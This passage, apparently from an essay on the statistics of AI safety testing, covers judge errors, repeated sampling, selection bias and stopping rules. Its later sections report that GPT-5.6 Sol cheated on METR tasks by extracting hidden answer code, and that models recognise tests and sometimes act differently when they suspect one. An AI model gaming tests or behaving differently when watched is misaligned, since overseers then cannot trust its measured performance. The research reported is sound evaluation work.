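$$p(v) = (1-\theta)\,q_0(v) + \theta\,q_1(v).$$

The evaluator observes only the left side. If the verdicts had nothing to do with the truth, $q_0$ and $q_1$ would both equal $p$, and the equation would hold for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. Unless something rules this out, the labels provide no information about the failure rate, however many there are. Assuming that real failures are flagged at least as often as harmless outputs doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that any method that always returns an interval and has 95% coverage without further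 assumptions must return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

In practice nobody thinks that AI judges are useless. But the evidence that they work comes from comparing their verdicts with labels known to be correct, and the evaluator has to bring that evidence in explicitly. Suppose such a comparison shows that the judge catches at least a share $a$ of real failures and clears at least a share $b$ of harmless outputs. If $\bar w$ is the share of outputs it flags, then $\bar w$ is at least $a\theta$ and at most $\theta + (1-b)(1-\theta)$. Rearranging gives

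$$\frac{\bar w + b - 1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{\bar w}{a},$$

with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1 if the formulas go beyond them. The correction for judge errors described earlier needs estimates of the error rates themselves and returns a single figure. This one needs only limits on them.

If the judge in the invented example caught at least 80% of failures and cleared at least 98% of harmless outputs, the pooled rate of 3% would become a range of 1.0–3.75%. If the evaluator could be sure only that the judge clears at least 97% of harmless outputs, the lower end would fall to zero, because false alarms could then account for every flag. When failures are rare, a one-point difference in the judge's accuracy on harmless outputs can greatly change the lower end of the range.

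Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried the method on 1,000 texts, of which experts had classed 65.0% as toxic. Three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, had labelled each text. Using each model's own error rates gave a range of 49.7–70.7% for the toxic share. Keeping only the number of models that flagged each text widened the range to 34.8–73.1%, because the count doesn't distinguish GPT-4's verdicts, which were right 82% of the time, from Claude-2's, which were right 53% of the time. Allowing for sampling error in the models' error rates widened the first range to 46.8–74.4%. All three ranges contain the true 65.0%, but they are wide for a test with known answers. Storing each model's verdict separately is an easy way to avoid making them wider.

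### Are the ranges too wide to use?

The usual complaint about such ranges is that they are too wide to be useful. Someone deciding whether to release a system can do little with "between 0.4% and 6%", and an evaluator who makes no assumptions can always truthfully report 0–100%, which gives no information about the rate.

Supporters of ranges reply that the width of a range shows which assumption the conclusion depends on. In the invented data, if every request resembles one of the batches, the failure rate is above 1% when less than 88% of requests resemble batch A and below 1% when more than about 89% do, however the rest are split between B and C. Sampling error aside, the release decision therefore depends almost entirely on batch A's share of use. A pooled rate of 3% does not show this. An evaluator with an extra month would learn more from classifying a random sample of real requests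 than from refining the estimates for batch B.

The same approach works for the uncovered share. An evaluator with 5% of use uncovered doesn't have to accept an upper rate of 5.9%, which assumes that every uncovered request fails. If batch A makes up at least 90% of the rest, the upper rate stays below 1% as long as no more than about 1.8% of uncovered requests fail. The evaluator could test that with a modest sample of those requests. The assumption that they all fail is hard to believe for ordinary traffic, because OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 to break its harassment policy only rarely in roughly representative conversations. It is more believable if the uncovered requests come from attackers.

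Well-chosen additional information can make a range much narrower. To study missing customer ratings, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong had language models read the service conversations of all customers, including those who left no rating. They assumed that, among customers with the same true opinion and recorded characteristics, the models' assessments were unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. They didn't need to assume that the assessments were accurate. In experiments based on real conversations, the ranges were about 89% narrower than those without this information. The assumption could be wrong, but readers can see what it is and how much it narrows the range.

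This answers the complaint about width better than the complaint that the limits are also guesses. An evaluator without usage logs has no more evidence for "at least 90% like batch A" than for an exact mix of 90%, 8% and 2%. The weaker statement is more likely to be true, but it can still be false, and a range of 0.4–0.96% looks as if it already accounts for all the uncertainty. Reporting how the range changes with the limit makes the guess visible, though whoever sets $u$ or $\Gamma$ still needs a reason for the value. If the threshold lies inside every range the evaluator can defend, the decision-maker also needs a separate rule for acting on a range.

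## Does running more tests reduce the uncertainty?

When the range of possible failure rates includes the release threshold, the evaluator can run more tests, but how much they help depends on what the evaluator adds. More runs of the same prompts give a more precise failure rate for each prompt, and more prompts from the same sources give a more precise rate for each source. Only prompts from a new source provide evidence about requests that the test leaves out.

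### Three ways to spend a testing budget

We can use the variance formula for a mean over prompts to calculate how the standard error of the pooled rate in the invented data would change with the test design. For the table, we assume that any new prompts come from batches A, B and C in the same proportions as before and vary as much as the existing 40.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
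|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 1.46 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.92 |
| 40 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.91 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.38 |

Running the same 40 prompts ten times as often would barely change the standard error, while spreading the original 2,000 runs over 400 prompts would more than halve it. However, someone would have to write the other 360 prompts, and five runs reveal little about any single prompt.

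All these figures describe uncertainty about the failure rate for the test's own mix of prompts. With 2,000 prompts, the 95% interval for that rate would be roughly 2.3–3.7%, but if the batch weights are unknown, the range for the failure rate in use would still be 0.4–6.0%.

Testing prompts from a new source can narrow that kind of range. Suppose again that 5% of requests resemble nothing in the test and that at least 90% of the rest resemble batch A. These assumptions gave a range of 0.38–5.9%. The evaluator now draws 300 requests at random from the uncovered 5%, runs each one once and sees no failures. The zero-failure rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate for uncovered requests at about 1%, which lowers the top of the range from 5.9% to 0.96%, leaving aside sampling error in the three batches. Using those 300 runs on the original prompts would have left the range unchanged. But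 an outside evaluator without access to real requests can't draw such a sample.

### What repeated runs achieve

More runs are useful when the question is about a particular prompt. If a prompt passes 1,000 runs instead of 50, the upper limit on its failure rate drops from about 6% to 0.3%. The tests described earlier, with 10,000 outputs per request, found failures that smaller samples would almost always miss. Repeating a test also shows how reliable a single run is.

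*The Instability of Safety* measures how often a model's answers to the same request receive different labels, using 876 harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words). An automated judge labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

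The paper's estimate that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts comes from only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A run misclassifies a prompt if its label differs from the most common label among the prompt's 20 responses across all temperatures. Three runs reduce the disagreement to about 5% and ten runs to about 2%. When the comparison is instead with the most common of five labels at the same temperature, a single run disagrees for 1.3% of prompts at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. By this measure, an evaluator who tests at temperature 0 gains little from repeating the test.

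The most common label is also a poor standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 14 times and fully answers it 6 times, the request counts as refused, and further runs will only make that classification more stable. A safety evaluator would want to know that the failure rate is around 30%.

Some of the instability comes from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses at temperature 0 for 154 requests, but the judge labeled those responses inconsistently for 9 of the requests. Some also comes from the three-way scale. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but this falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as a failure and to 11.4% if it counts as a refusal. Instability also depends on which requests are tested. In an exploratory analysis, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm, so a test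 with fewer copyright requests would probably have made the models look more stable.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* argues more strongly for repeated testing. It tests four models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0 and fewer at higher temperatures. In a conventional test with three runs per prompt, two of the models look almost equally safe, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scoring 0.989 out of 1 and Google's small Gemma 3N E4B scoring 0.978. With 100 runs, their failure rates are 7.8% and 19.5%. The paper concludes that shallow testing hid the difference.

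The number of runs can't explain this result. The average failure rate has the same expected value with 3 runs per prompt as with 100, and extra runs only reduce the noise around it. The paper's scoring rule gives 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for one that doesn't clearly refuse, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. Under this rule, the labels from the 100-run test would give Gemma a score of about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. These figures differ from the published scores by too much to be chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the way the responses were scored.

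A shorter paper by the same author, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, claims that estimates of the failure probability rise as runs accumulate. That is true of the any-failure rate, which can never fall as the number of runs grows, but there is no reason to expect it of the average. The paper's own three-run test found failures in about 14.4% of responses, hardly a figure near zero. In the test of 5,694 prompts described earlier, the average was almost identical with 5 runs per prompt and with 150. (The two papers by this author also report the same calibration experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.)

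Both papers find that estimates stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That number of runs is reasonable for estimating an average over the whole set. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, 50 runs give an estimate of its failure rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and averaging over 90 such prompts reduces the error to about 0.3 points. An evaluator who cares about one particular prompt needs many more than 50 runs.

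### Do these rates carry over to deployment?

The stress-testing paper multiplies each model's failure rate by the number of queries a system receives. For 100,000 queries, this gives about 19,500 failures for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether queries are independent, although the paper describes the calculation as an approximation that assumes they are. Independence affects only how much the actual number is likely to differ from the expected one. The calculation requires the tested failure rate to equal the average rate over the queries that users send.

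That is very unlikely here, because the test uses only prompts from risk categories such as fraud and weapons. If one query in a thousand resembled the test prompts and the rest never caused a failure, Gemma would fail about 20 times in 100,000 queries, not 19,500. The paper limits its estimates to the prompts and settings it tested, and doesn't model adaptive or adversarial behaviour or long-term drift. The figure of 19,500 is best read as the expected number of failures if users sent only these 90 prompts, all equally often.

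The comparison between the two models might hold up better than the absolute numbers. If both fail only on requests like those in the test, Gemma will fail about 2.5 times as often, whatever share of use those requests make up. But this ratio depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
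| Also responses that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent responses | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often declines without saying so clearly, while GPT-OSS is more likely to produce gibberish. Someone has to decide which of these behaviors matter in deployment, and running more tests won't help with that decision.

Temperature also affects the failure rate. GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at temperature 0.8, whereas in the calibration experiment Gemma's rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. A rate measured at temperature 0 can therefore be too high or too low for a product that runs at another temperature. The refusal study covers only small open models and plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and says that larger or closed models may behave differently.

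### Urns that stay the same and urns that change

Repeating a test reveals a failure rate if the process that produces the results stays the same. Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls meets this condition because the mix is fixed.

Suppose instead that every draw comes from a new urn, and the player knows only that each urn holds between 30 and 50 red balls out of 100. The player can't tell the urns apart, but their contents may differ. In *IID*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) call such trials "independently and indistinguishably distributed", a variation on the usual "independently and identically distributed". They point out that one can't use the standard Bayesian model to distinguish identical trials from trials that merely look alike to the observer.

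A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti explains why. A Bayesian with a single prior and the same information about every trial will assign the same probability to a series of results in any order. De Finetti showed that, for an endless series, such a person must reason as if every trial came from one fixed but unknown distribution, which enough data would reveal. They start with no information about how the urns differ and end up believing that the differences don't matter.

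Epstein and Seo (2015) likewise note that this way of describing repeated experiments combines uncertainty about the distribution with certainty that the trials are independent and identical. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) criticizes the Bayesian model for describing people who are "implausibly ambitious about what they can learn in complicated environments".

If the urns change, the share of red draws may never settle. Imagine that the first 100 urns hold 30 red balls each, the next 10,000 hold 50, and the next million hold 30 again. The share will be about 30% after the first 100 draws, almost 50% after the next 10,000, and close to 30% again after the next million. If the pattern continues and the stretches keep growing at this rate, the share will keep swinging between about 30% and 50%.

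However, it can't stay outside those limits. Under the ordinary law of large numbers, the average of many independent, identical trials converges to their mean. *A Strong Law of Large Numbers for Capacities* (Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2005) proves a version for trials whose probabilities are uncertain. It replaces the probability of an event with a *capacity*, which can be read as the event's lower probability. In the example, red has a lower probability of 0.3 and black of 0.5. These sum to less than one because the player doesn't know how to divide the remaining 0.2. Trials count as identically distributed if they have the same capacities, even if the true probabilities differ from trial to trial.

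If $\bar X_n$ is the share of failures in the first $n$ trials, and $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ are the lower and upper failure rates, then with lower probability one

$$\underline{p} \;\le\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} \bar X_n \;\le\; \limsup_{n\to\infty} \bar X_n \;\le\; \overline{p}.$$

The two middle terms are the lowest and highest values that the average keeps coming back to, however long the trials continue. When the lower and upper rates are equal, the average must converge to that value, which is the ordinary law of large numbers. Otherwise, someone with these beliefs can be sure only that the average will end up somewhere in the interval between the two rates.

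The theorem requires the capacity to be "totally monotone", a technical condition that not every set of distributions satisfies. Zhang (2026), in *The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity*, proves the same limits without it. He also asks whether the average can settle anywhere between them, and the answer depends on what "independent" means. Under the definition that Maccheroni and Marinacci use, the values that the average keeps returning to fill the whole interval in some examples and only part of it in others. Zhang then adopts a stricter definition, called Fubini independence, which allows one to calculate the capacities of certain combined events one trial at a time. Under this definition and some further technical conditions, the upper probability that the average converges to the lower rate is one, and so is the upper probability that it converges to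 the upper rate. The stated beliefs therefore give no reason to rule out either outcome, though neither has to happen.

An example in *On Independence for Capacities to Fit Ellsberg's Model* (Huang and Lin, 2017) shows how much the definition of independence can matter. A player draws one ball from each of two urns, each with a probability of red between 0.3 and 0.5, and wins if the colours differ. The player's chance of winning is at most 0.5 if the urns are filled separately. It can be higher if someone who wants the player to win fills the second urn after seeing the first ball. This person puts in 30 red and 70 black balls after a red ball, and 50 of each after a black ball. If the first urn was half red, the chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. An attacker who reads each response before choosing the next prompt has the same kind of advantage, so a calculation that treats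 the attacker's prompts as separate draws can understate the risk.

Repeated runs of one prompt under fixed settings are draws from a single urn, but user requests are more like draws from a series of urns, because the mix of requests may change from month to month. If any mix of batches A, B and C is possible in any month, next year's failure rate could still be anywhere from 0.4% to 6.0%, even if perfect records show a rate of 0.9% for the past year.

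Most evaluators would find that too pessimistic, with some justification. If a stable random process chose each month's mix, the months would be a sample from one distribution and their average would converge. A developer can also compare early months with later ones. Steady rates over a long period make a sudden jump less plausible, but relying on them assumes that whatever kept the mix steady will continue.

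### When 2.3 million responses are worth 400

A large sample can mislead even if the population never changes, because some of its members may be more likely than others to enter the sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error. Take a population of $N$ members and a sample of $n$ of them, so that the sampled share is $f = n/N$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the value being measured, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that value. Then

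$$\text{sample mean} - \text{population mean} \;=\; \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

The derivation uses an indicator $R$, which is 1 for members in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The error equals the covariance between $R$ and the measured value, divided by $f$. Since $R$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, the covariance is $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing by $f$ gives the formula. The formula holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct. In a safety test, the judge's mistakes would be an additional source of error.

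Meng applies the formula to polling before the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and voting for Donald Trump, meaning his voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, respond with this correlation. The middle factor is $\sqrt{0.99/0.01}$, or about 9.95, and the standard deviation of a nearly even vote is about 0.5. The error is therefore 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points.

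A random sample of $m$ people has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, which equals 2.5 points when $m$ is about 400. The 2.3 million responses therefore give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. Treating them as random would give a standard error of 0.03 points, roughly a seventy-fifth of the actual error. Meng warns that collecting more data of this kind makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

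The correlation looks negligible, but truly random sampling keeps it near $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.00007 for 230 million voters. According to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a 99% sample gives almost no error even if the selection is somewhat biased, because the middle factor is then only 0.1. The paper adds that people wrongly expect large samples well short of 99% to be nearly as good. A safety test covers a tiny fraction of the requests that a widely used system receives.

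The same calculation works for the invented data set. Suppose its 40 prompts come from a million requests in use, which have the 90%, 8% and 2% mix assumed earlier. The failure rate across the million is then about 0.9%, so the pooled rate of 3% is 2.1 percentage points too high. With 40 requests out of a million, the middle factor is about 158, and the failure rates of individual requests have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. A correlation of 0.004 would produce the whole error. Testing two or three requests drawn at random from the million, each often enough to measure its failure rate, would give an error of about the same size on average.

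Increasing the test to 4,000 prompts from the same sources would leave the error at 2.1 points. The middle factor would fall to about 16, but the correlation would rise to about 0.04 because the test would include far more of the requests that its designers prefer. The standard error, however, would fall to a tenth of its former size, which would make the interval around 3% look much more convincing.

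The formula can't correct an estimate in advance, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the population mean. Meng could estimate the correlation only because the election had revealed how people voted. He suggests that such estimates can still inform later studies that collect and analyse data in a similar way. A developer could likewise compare each test result with the failure rate after release and use the gap as a guide to the next test's error. The gap would be an unreliable guide if the developer chose the next prompts differently.

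## Can the way the tests were chosen be ignored?

Evaluators often don't know how the prompts they inherit were chosen, and sometimes they don't need to know. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin treated unseen results as missing data and worked out when the selection is *ignorable*, meaning that an analyst can use the observed results as if no selection had taken place.

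### Rubin's condition

Imagine a complete record of how a system would respond to every prompt in the target population. The evaluator sees one part of it, $Y_{\text{obs}}$, and the other part, $Y_{\text{mis}}$, is missing. Let $R$ be the list of which results the evaluator sees, $\theta$ the failure rates, and $\phi$ the habits of whoever did the selecting. Rubin's main condition has the name *missing at random*:

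$$\Pr(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}, \phi) = \Pr(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, \phi).$$

In words, the missing results have no influence on the selection beyond what the observed results already account for. A second condition is that $\theta$ and $\phi$ are unrelated, so that the selector's habits reveal nothing about the failure rates. The probability of everything the evaluator sees then splits into two factors:

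$$\Pr(Y_{\text{obs}}, R \mid \theta, \phi) = \Pr(Y_{\text{obs}} \mid \theta) \times \Pr(R \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, \phi).$$

Only the first factor contains the failure rates, so the second makes no difference when we ask which failure rates fit the data best.

The condition can hold without random selection, despite its name. An evaluator who tests ten times as many fraud prompts as cooking prompts can satisfy it, as long as they analyze the two topics separately and weight each by its share of use. Meng's election survey violates it because people's willingness to respond was related to the votes that the survey didn't record.

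Rubin showed that these conditions are enough for Bayesian methods and other methods that rely only on the likelihood. P-values and ordinary confidence intervals require stronger conditions, because they depend on results that could have occurred but didn't.

### Prompts that an earlier model failed

Batch B of the invented data set holds 15 prompts that an earlier model failed. Suppose someone chose them by running 500 prompts on that model and keeping every failure. If the log of all 500 results still exists, the selection depends only on recorded results and is ignorable. But the evaluator still can't calculate the new model's failure rate on the 500 prompts, because nobody has run it on the 485 that the earlier model passed. The batch is only 3% of the pool, so its 5.5% failure rate contributes 0.16 percentage points to the pool's rate. If the new model fails no more often on the other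 485 prompts than on these 15, the pool's rate is between 0.16% and 5.5%. Running the new model on a random 100 of the 485 would narrow that range without the assumption. If the log is lost, the evaluator also doesn't know what share of the pool the batch represents.

It is also a mistake to estimate a model's failure rate using only the runs that caused prompts to be selected. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and an evaluator runs each prompt once and keeps the ten or so that fail. The model failed every one of the selected runs, but it would fail only 1% of the time if those prompts were run again. A new model that is no safer would therefore look like a huge improvement when tested on those prompts. Including all 1,000 original runs in the analysis avoids this problem because the data then contain every result that influenced the selection.

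OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved, are a published example of this kind of selection. Williams and colleagues checked how well results on these prompts predicted changes in use across three successive updates of the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of one type of forbidden content in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of these cases, while a new model's replies to recent, representative conversations did so in 12. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in use.

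The comparison is a little harsh. Three of the six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the extremism prompts. Without those three cases, the scores are 7 out of 10 and 9 out of 10, a small difference with so few cases.

### Stopping at the first failure

Some evaluators run a prompt until it fails and then move on. Suppose a prompt fails for the first time on run 20, and the evaluator wants to know whether its failure rate is below 10%. The usual test calculates a p-value, which here is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the rate were exactly 10%.

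If the evaluator had planned 20 runs, the results at least this favourable are no failures or one failure:

$$0.9^{20} + 20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 0.39.$$

If the plan was to stop at the first failure, they are all the cases in which the first 19 runs are clean:

$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.14.$$

The same 20 results therefore give two different p-values, depending on what the evaluator intended to do.

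A Bayesian gets the same answer under both plans. For a failure rate $p$, the probability of the data is $20p(1-p)^{19}$ under the first plan and $p(1-p)^{19}$ under the second, and the constant 20 cancels in the posterior. With a uniform prior, the probability that the rate is below 10% is about 64% either way. Rubin's condition explains the agreement, because whether run 21 took place depended only on the first 20 results, and the evaluator has all of them.

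Bayesians find it absurd that an evaluator's private plans should affect what we can conclude about an AI system from a log. Their opponents reply that a p-value measures how often a procedure misleads people, which depends on its stopping rule. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and an evaluator hopes to show that it is lower. With 29 planned runs, the chance of wrongly concluding this at the 5% level is 4.7%. If the evaluator instead checks after every run and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, the chance is about 10% by run 76, and it approaches 100% as the number of runs grows.

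The Bayesian can correctly answer that posteriors are still right on average. If systems' true failure rates follow the prior, then 95% of the systems given a 95% posterior probability of being safe are in fact safe, whatever the stopping rule. But this offers little protection to a reader who has good reason to reject the prior.

Stopping at the first failure distorts simple averages, whichever side is right about p-values. For a prompt with a 1% failure rate, the observed share of failures (one divided by the number of runs) averages about 4.7%, because an early failure produces a very high share. Pooling runs across prompts with different failure rates underestimates the average rate. Suppose half the prompts fail 50% of the time and half fail 1% of the time. The average failure rate is 25.5%, but the first kind of prompt takes two runs on average to fail and the second takes 100. The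 pooled rate is therefore about 2 failures in 102 runs, or 2%. A model that estimates each prompt's rate separately avoids both errors, at least if the prior is reasonable.

### Confidence sequences

An evaluator who wants error guarantees without fixing the number of runs can use a *confidence sequence*, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967. It gives an interval $C_n$ after each run $n$, such that

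$$\Pr(p \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 0.95.$$

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value when the sample size is chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the guarantee holds no matter when or why the evaluator stops testing.

One way to construct it is to imagine a series of bets. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the rate is exactly 1%. Each clean run multiplies the gambler's money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the rate really is 1%, the average multiplier is

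$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1,$$

so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who starts a fair game of this kind with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler does reach $20, the evaluator can stop and reject a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

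That takes 332 runs without a failure, or 587 runs if one of them fails. If the number of runs were fixed in advance, the evaluator would need 299 without a failure or 473 with at most one. The extra runs are needed because the evaluator is allowed to continue after a failure.

To get an interval, the evaluator imagines a separate gambler, starting with $1, betting against each possible failure rate, and keeps the rates whose gamblers have not yet reached $20. If each gambler spreads the starting dollar evenly over all alternative rates, one failure in 20 runs gives an interval from about 0.01% to 34%, compared with 0.1% to 25% for the Clopper-Pearson interval. Other ways of spreading the dollar give narrower intervals for rare failures, but the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the results.

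A confidence sequence solves only the problem of when to stop testing. It still requires every run to come from the same process and the evaluator to publish all the runs.

### Suites that nobody reports

The Bayesian argument about stopping justifies ignoring selection only when readers see all the results that influenced the selection. If an evaluator publishes one suite because its result was good and withholds another because its result was bad, which results are missing depends on the missing results' own values, so Rubin's condition fails.

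Suppose an evaluator runs five suites of 20 runs each and publishes only one that had no failures. If the system fails 1% of the time, a single suite has an 82% chance of being clean. If it fails 10% of the time, the chance is 12%. A reader who thinks there was only one suite would conclude that the clean result is 6.7 times as likely with the lower rate. But the chance of at least one clean suite in five is nearly 100% with the lower rate and 48% with the higher one, so the result is only 2.1 times as likely with the lower rate. A Bayesian who knows about the other four suites has to use the second ratio. One who doesn't know about them will be overconfident, and no choice of stopping rule or prior will correct that.

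Readers of AI evaluations can rarely tell how many results they are missing. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes a related gap in the public record on 62 AI systems, where estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems but none of the 35 open ones. Costa concludes that the missingness is "unlikely to be ignorable", because disclosure depends on the developer, the type of access and the date. Unpublished safety suites are a harder case, because outsiders can list the systems that lack a compute figure but can't list tests that nobody mentioned.

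Contracts can also affect what gets published. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

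The usual remedy is to register the analysis before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues did this for their comparison of challenging prompts with replies to representative conversations, then revised the analysis twice. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts they registered before GPT-5.4's release, and 0.006 after they improved the simulation without having looked at the outcomes. It rose to 0.047 when they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts, which they found after seeing the outcomes. Reporting only the 0.006 would have made the evidence look much stronger. They published all three figures and said that the 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation.

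### Three results from one set of runs

Selection can also happen after testing, when evaluators decide which runs to count. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter, though it measured capability, not safety. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

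| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

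The choice to discard the doubtful runs can be ignored only if, on any given task, the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others had it not cheated. A model may well cheat most when it can't find an honest solution, and in that case discarding those runs makes it look more capable than it is. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is a large part of why the interval is so wide.

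Safety evaluators face the same choice with runs that crash, run out of time or produce gibberish. Suppose 100 of the 1,940 clean runs in the invented data set had crashed before the system finished its answer. The failure rate would be 3.0% if crashes count as safe, 3.2% if the evaluator discards them, and 8.0% if they count as failures. The evaluator can report all three rates without running more tests.

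### The same questions through another interface

Rubin's condition concerns which results the evaluator sees. It assumes that each result would have been the same outside the test, which may not hold if the test conditions differ from those in actual use or if the model behaves differently because it is being tested.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, changed only how they reached the model. They put 401 multiple-choice questions from two tests, BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (general safety), to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface for software developers. On each route, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without, collecting 4,812 responses in total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

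| Test | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate without search and the website was more accurate with it. An evaluator who tested only the API without search would have reported 88.5% accuracy, although people using the website with search would get 84.4%. On BBQ, the differences between the interfaces were not statistically significant.

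Some of the disagreement between the API and the website is ordinary randomness. On BBQ without search, two runs through the API gave different answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 10.0% for two runs through the website and 13.0% for one run through each. The paper also makes the stronger claim that a safeguard is useless if resubmitting a question gets around it, but it has little evidence of inconsistent refusals, since the model declined to answer only six times, on four BBQ questions. The study covers one model and users who were not logged in, and multiple-choice accuracy may not change in the same way as the rate of harmful answers.

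The form of the question can have larger effects. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly six language models were influenced by a single fact, using 300 pairs of scenarios that were identical except for one fact that made an action safe or unsafe. A checkpoint-style procedure, in which the model decides whether to let a proposed action through, raised the measured influence by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points. A system that reliably rejects unsafe proposals may therefore be less careful when it chooses its own actions.

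### Do models recognise tests?

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would produce, and 1 is perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families.

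Williams and colleagues found even clearer differences with OpenAI's own data. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the tests were easy to recognize because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py".

Both experiments asked the model directly, so they show what models can recognise when prompted. Models mention being tested much less often on their own. GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% of runs in one group of tests for misaligned behaviour and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished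 test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Suspecting a test matters for a failure rate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots. In hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

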